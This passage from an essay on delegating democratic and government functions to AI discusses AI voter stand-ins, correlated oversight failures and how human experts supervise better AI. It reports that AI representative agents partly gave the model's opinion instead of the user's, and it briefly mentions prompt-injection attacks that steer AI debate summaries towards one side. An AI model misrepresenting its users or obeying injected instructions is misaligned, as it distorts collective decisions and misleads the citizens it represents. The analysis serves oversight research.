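Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster while hardly anyone fights back. Kulveit and colleagues consider how each loss of influence leads to the next, but he argues that they neglect opposing forces such as protest, political conflict and changes in what people think AI is for. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. The expectation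 of powerful AI could set off conflict well before the technology arrives, so the path might branch or reverse.

Jedlička is right that steady decline is only one possibility, and the British survey offers some support, since most people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. But protest works best while people still have something to withhold. A strike by tax inspectors, for example, matters only if inspectors still collect the tax. His objection is therefore a reason to think early resistance more likely, but it doesn't show that late resistance would succeed. It is also a reason not to wait for clear evidence of harm before deciding which powers to keep.

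### Could AI supply the missing input?

Perhaps people don't need to give up input for better output. AI could work out what each person wants and take it into account in thousands of decisions she has no time to study. Current proposals consult everyone, unlike the computer in Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, which interviews a single "voter of the year" and then names the government (recalled in Revel and Pénigaud, 2025, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*).

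In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested how well language models could predict the political choices of 267 Brazilians, who had chosen between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. He trained six models on half of the participants and had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. In most comparisons, the models did better than assuming that people always prefer their own candidate's proposals. Adding predictions to a small random sample also gave a more accurate estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

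An AI representative that gets nearly one choice in four wrong isn't accurate enough to vote on anyone's behalf. These models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and newer ones would probably do better. A more lasting worry is that all six predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. Unless errors are spread evenly across groups, such a system gives some groups more influence than others, even as its average accuracy improves.

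AI representation is most promising for people who would otherwise have no influence. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) tested AI stand-ins for voters who abstain and found that they could bring back winning projects that low turnout would have excluded. But abstaining can be a choice, and someone who abstains because she distrusts the process might object to a machine voting for her.

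*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) deployed such representatives on a public website. An AI agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and then joins debates on her behalf, where it states her opinion and ranks possible group statements. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who agree to be interviewed may be unusual. Still, it suggests that the agents were partly giving the language model's opinion instead of the user's.

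Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. Some may have been satisfied, but others probably never looked, since the site was meant to save them the effort. Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort a collective decision while making it appear that very many people took part, and that those people might never notice. Outsiders could exploit this too. Gudiño-Rosero also studied attacks in which someone writes a contribution that is really an instruction to the AI summarising a debate, to push the summary towards one side.

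More accurate prediction would fix much of this, but not all. Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no already formed collective will for a machine to find, since the wording of a question and the debate about it help to form what people want. They recommend using AI summaries of opinion to help people see where they agree, and warn against making the results binding. Ovadya and colleagues rank democratic processes by how much power they have, from informing whoever is in charge, through making binding decisions, to controlling when and how people decide. On this scale, Revel and Pénigaud would keep inferred preferences at the informing end.

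Voters can remove a government that wants to stay, but even a perfect prediction that they would like to remove it has no effect unless whoever runs the system acts on it. Inferred preferences can therefore improve what a government knows about its citizens, but the need for that knowledge was already becoming a weaker reason for participation. They do little to secure citizens' equal standing or protect them from domination.

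### Many delegations, each of them sensible

A parliament usually decides whether to hand government functions over to AI one at a time. It might decide whether to automate housing benefit, and a year later whether to automate the tribunal that hears appeals. Each choice may pass every test even if the combination does not, because parliament assesses each one as though the rest of government will stay the same.

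Suppose an appeals tribunal, an audit office and a parliamentary committee all check the housing benefit system. Each catches 80% of serious faults, and they make their mistakes independently, so only one serious fault in 125 escapes all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Then each body adopts the same AI model that the benefit office uses. Each may now catch 90% on its own. But if they all miss the same faults, one in ten gets through, which is more than twelve times as many as before, even though each body has improved.

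Using models from different companies would help, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The example also shows that before a legislature approves another delegation, it should ask who would notice if the system failed and whether those people depend on the same system.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process across whole societies. Companies, media and governments all face pressure to adopt AI to save money and keep up with competitors, so people may lose influence over all of them at once. People who lose influence in one area also depend more on another. For example, someone who can no longer earn a living from work turns to the state for support at a time when the state depends less on her.

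Delegation becomes harder to reverse as people get used to it. Stone and Mittelstadt cite research suggesting that people become less willing to question an institution as it becomes a larger part of their daily lives. The loss of skilled staff, which Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success," also makes it harder for a government to turn back. The model above used a fixed cost of failure of 2,500, but in practice that cost would probably rise as more offices lost the ability to work without AI. A delegation that was worth making in its first year might therefore not be worth keeping in its twentieth, even if the system had become more accurate.

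### What happens to the human experts?

Central bankers and regulators have told elected politicians for decades that some decisions should be left to those with the most expertise. If an AI system becomes more expert than these officials, the same argument counts against leaving those decisions to them.

Expert bodies don't immediately lose their authority when an AI system makes better decisions, because that authority comes from a law. But parliament has less reason to keep that law. The commitment argument protects central bankers better, since it never depended on superior knowledge, but they would still have to explain why the central bank should not at least follow the system's advice.

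The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, whose argument Stone and Mittelstadt discuss, point out that legislatures give agencies power because of their expertise. Officials undercut that justification when they rely on an AI system they don't understand, because their agency is then passing on decisions it lacks the expertise to judge.

Experts could instead supervise the system, but this becomes harder as it improves. Suppose a decision has two options, the AI is right 99% of the time, the committee is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in about 11% of cases, and the AI is right in eleven out of twelve of those. If the committee overruled the AI every time they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 99% to 90%. A supervisor should therefore trust her own judgment less in these disagreements as the system improves, which is close to what Danaher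 found in the chess teams.

Supervisors therefore need a reason to step in other than thinking the answer looks wrong. They could look for signs of tampering, a situation unlike any in the system's tests, or complaints concentrated in one group of people. A great economist might be bad at this work because it is different from setting interest rates.

They would also still have to be able to take over, and people lose skills they don't use. A central bank could have its committee set the rate without the system at one meeting in ten. With the figures above, and a loss of 100 for each wrong decision, the committee's extra mistakes would add an average loss of 9 at each of those meetings, or 0.9 per decision across all meetings. Borrowers would bear that loss in some years, but it is small compared with the expected loss of 25 per decision from a 1% chance of unstoppable failure, provided that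 the practice leaves the committee able to stop one.
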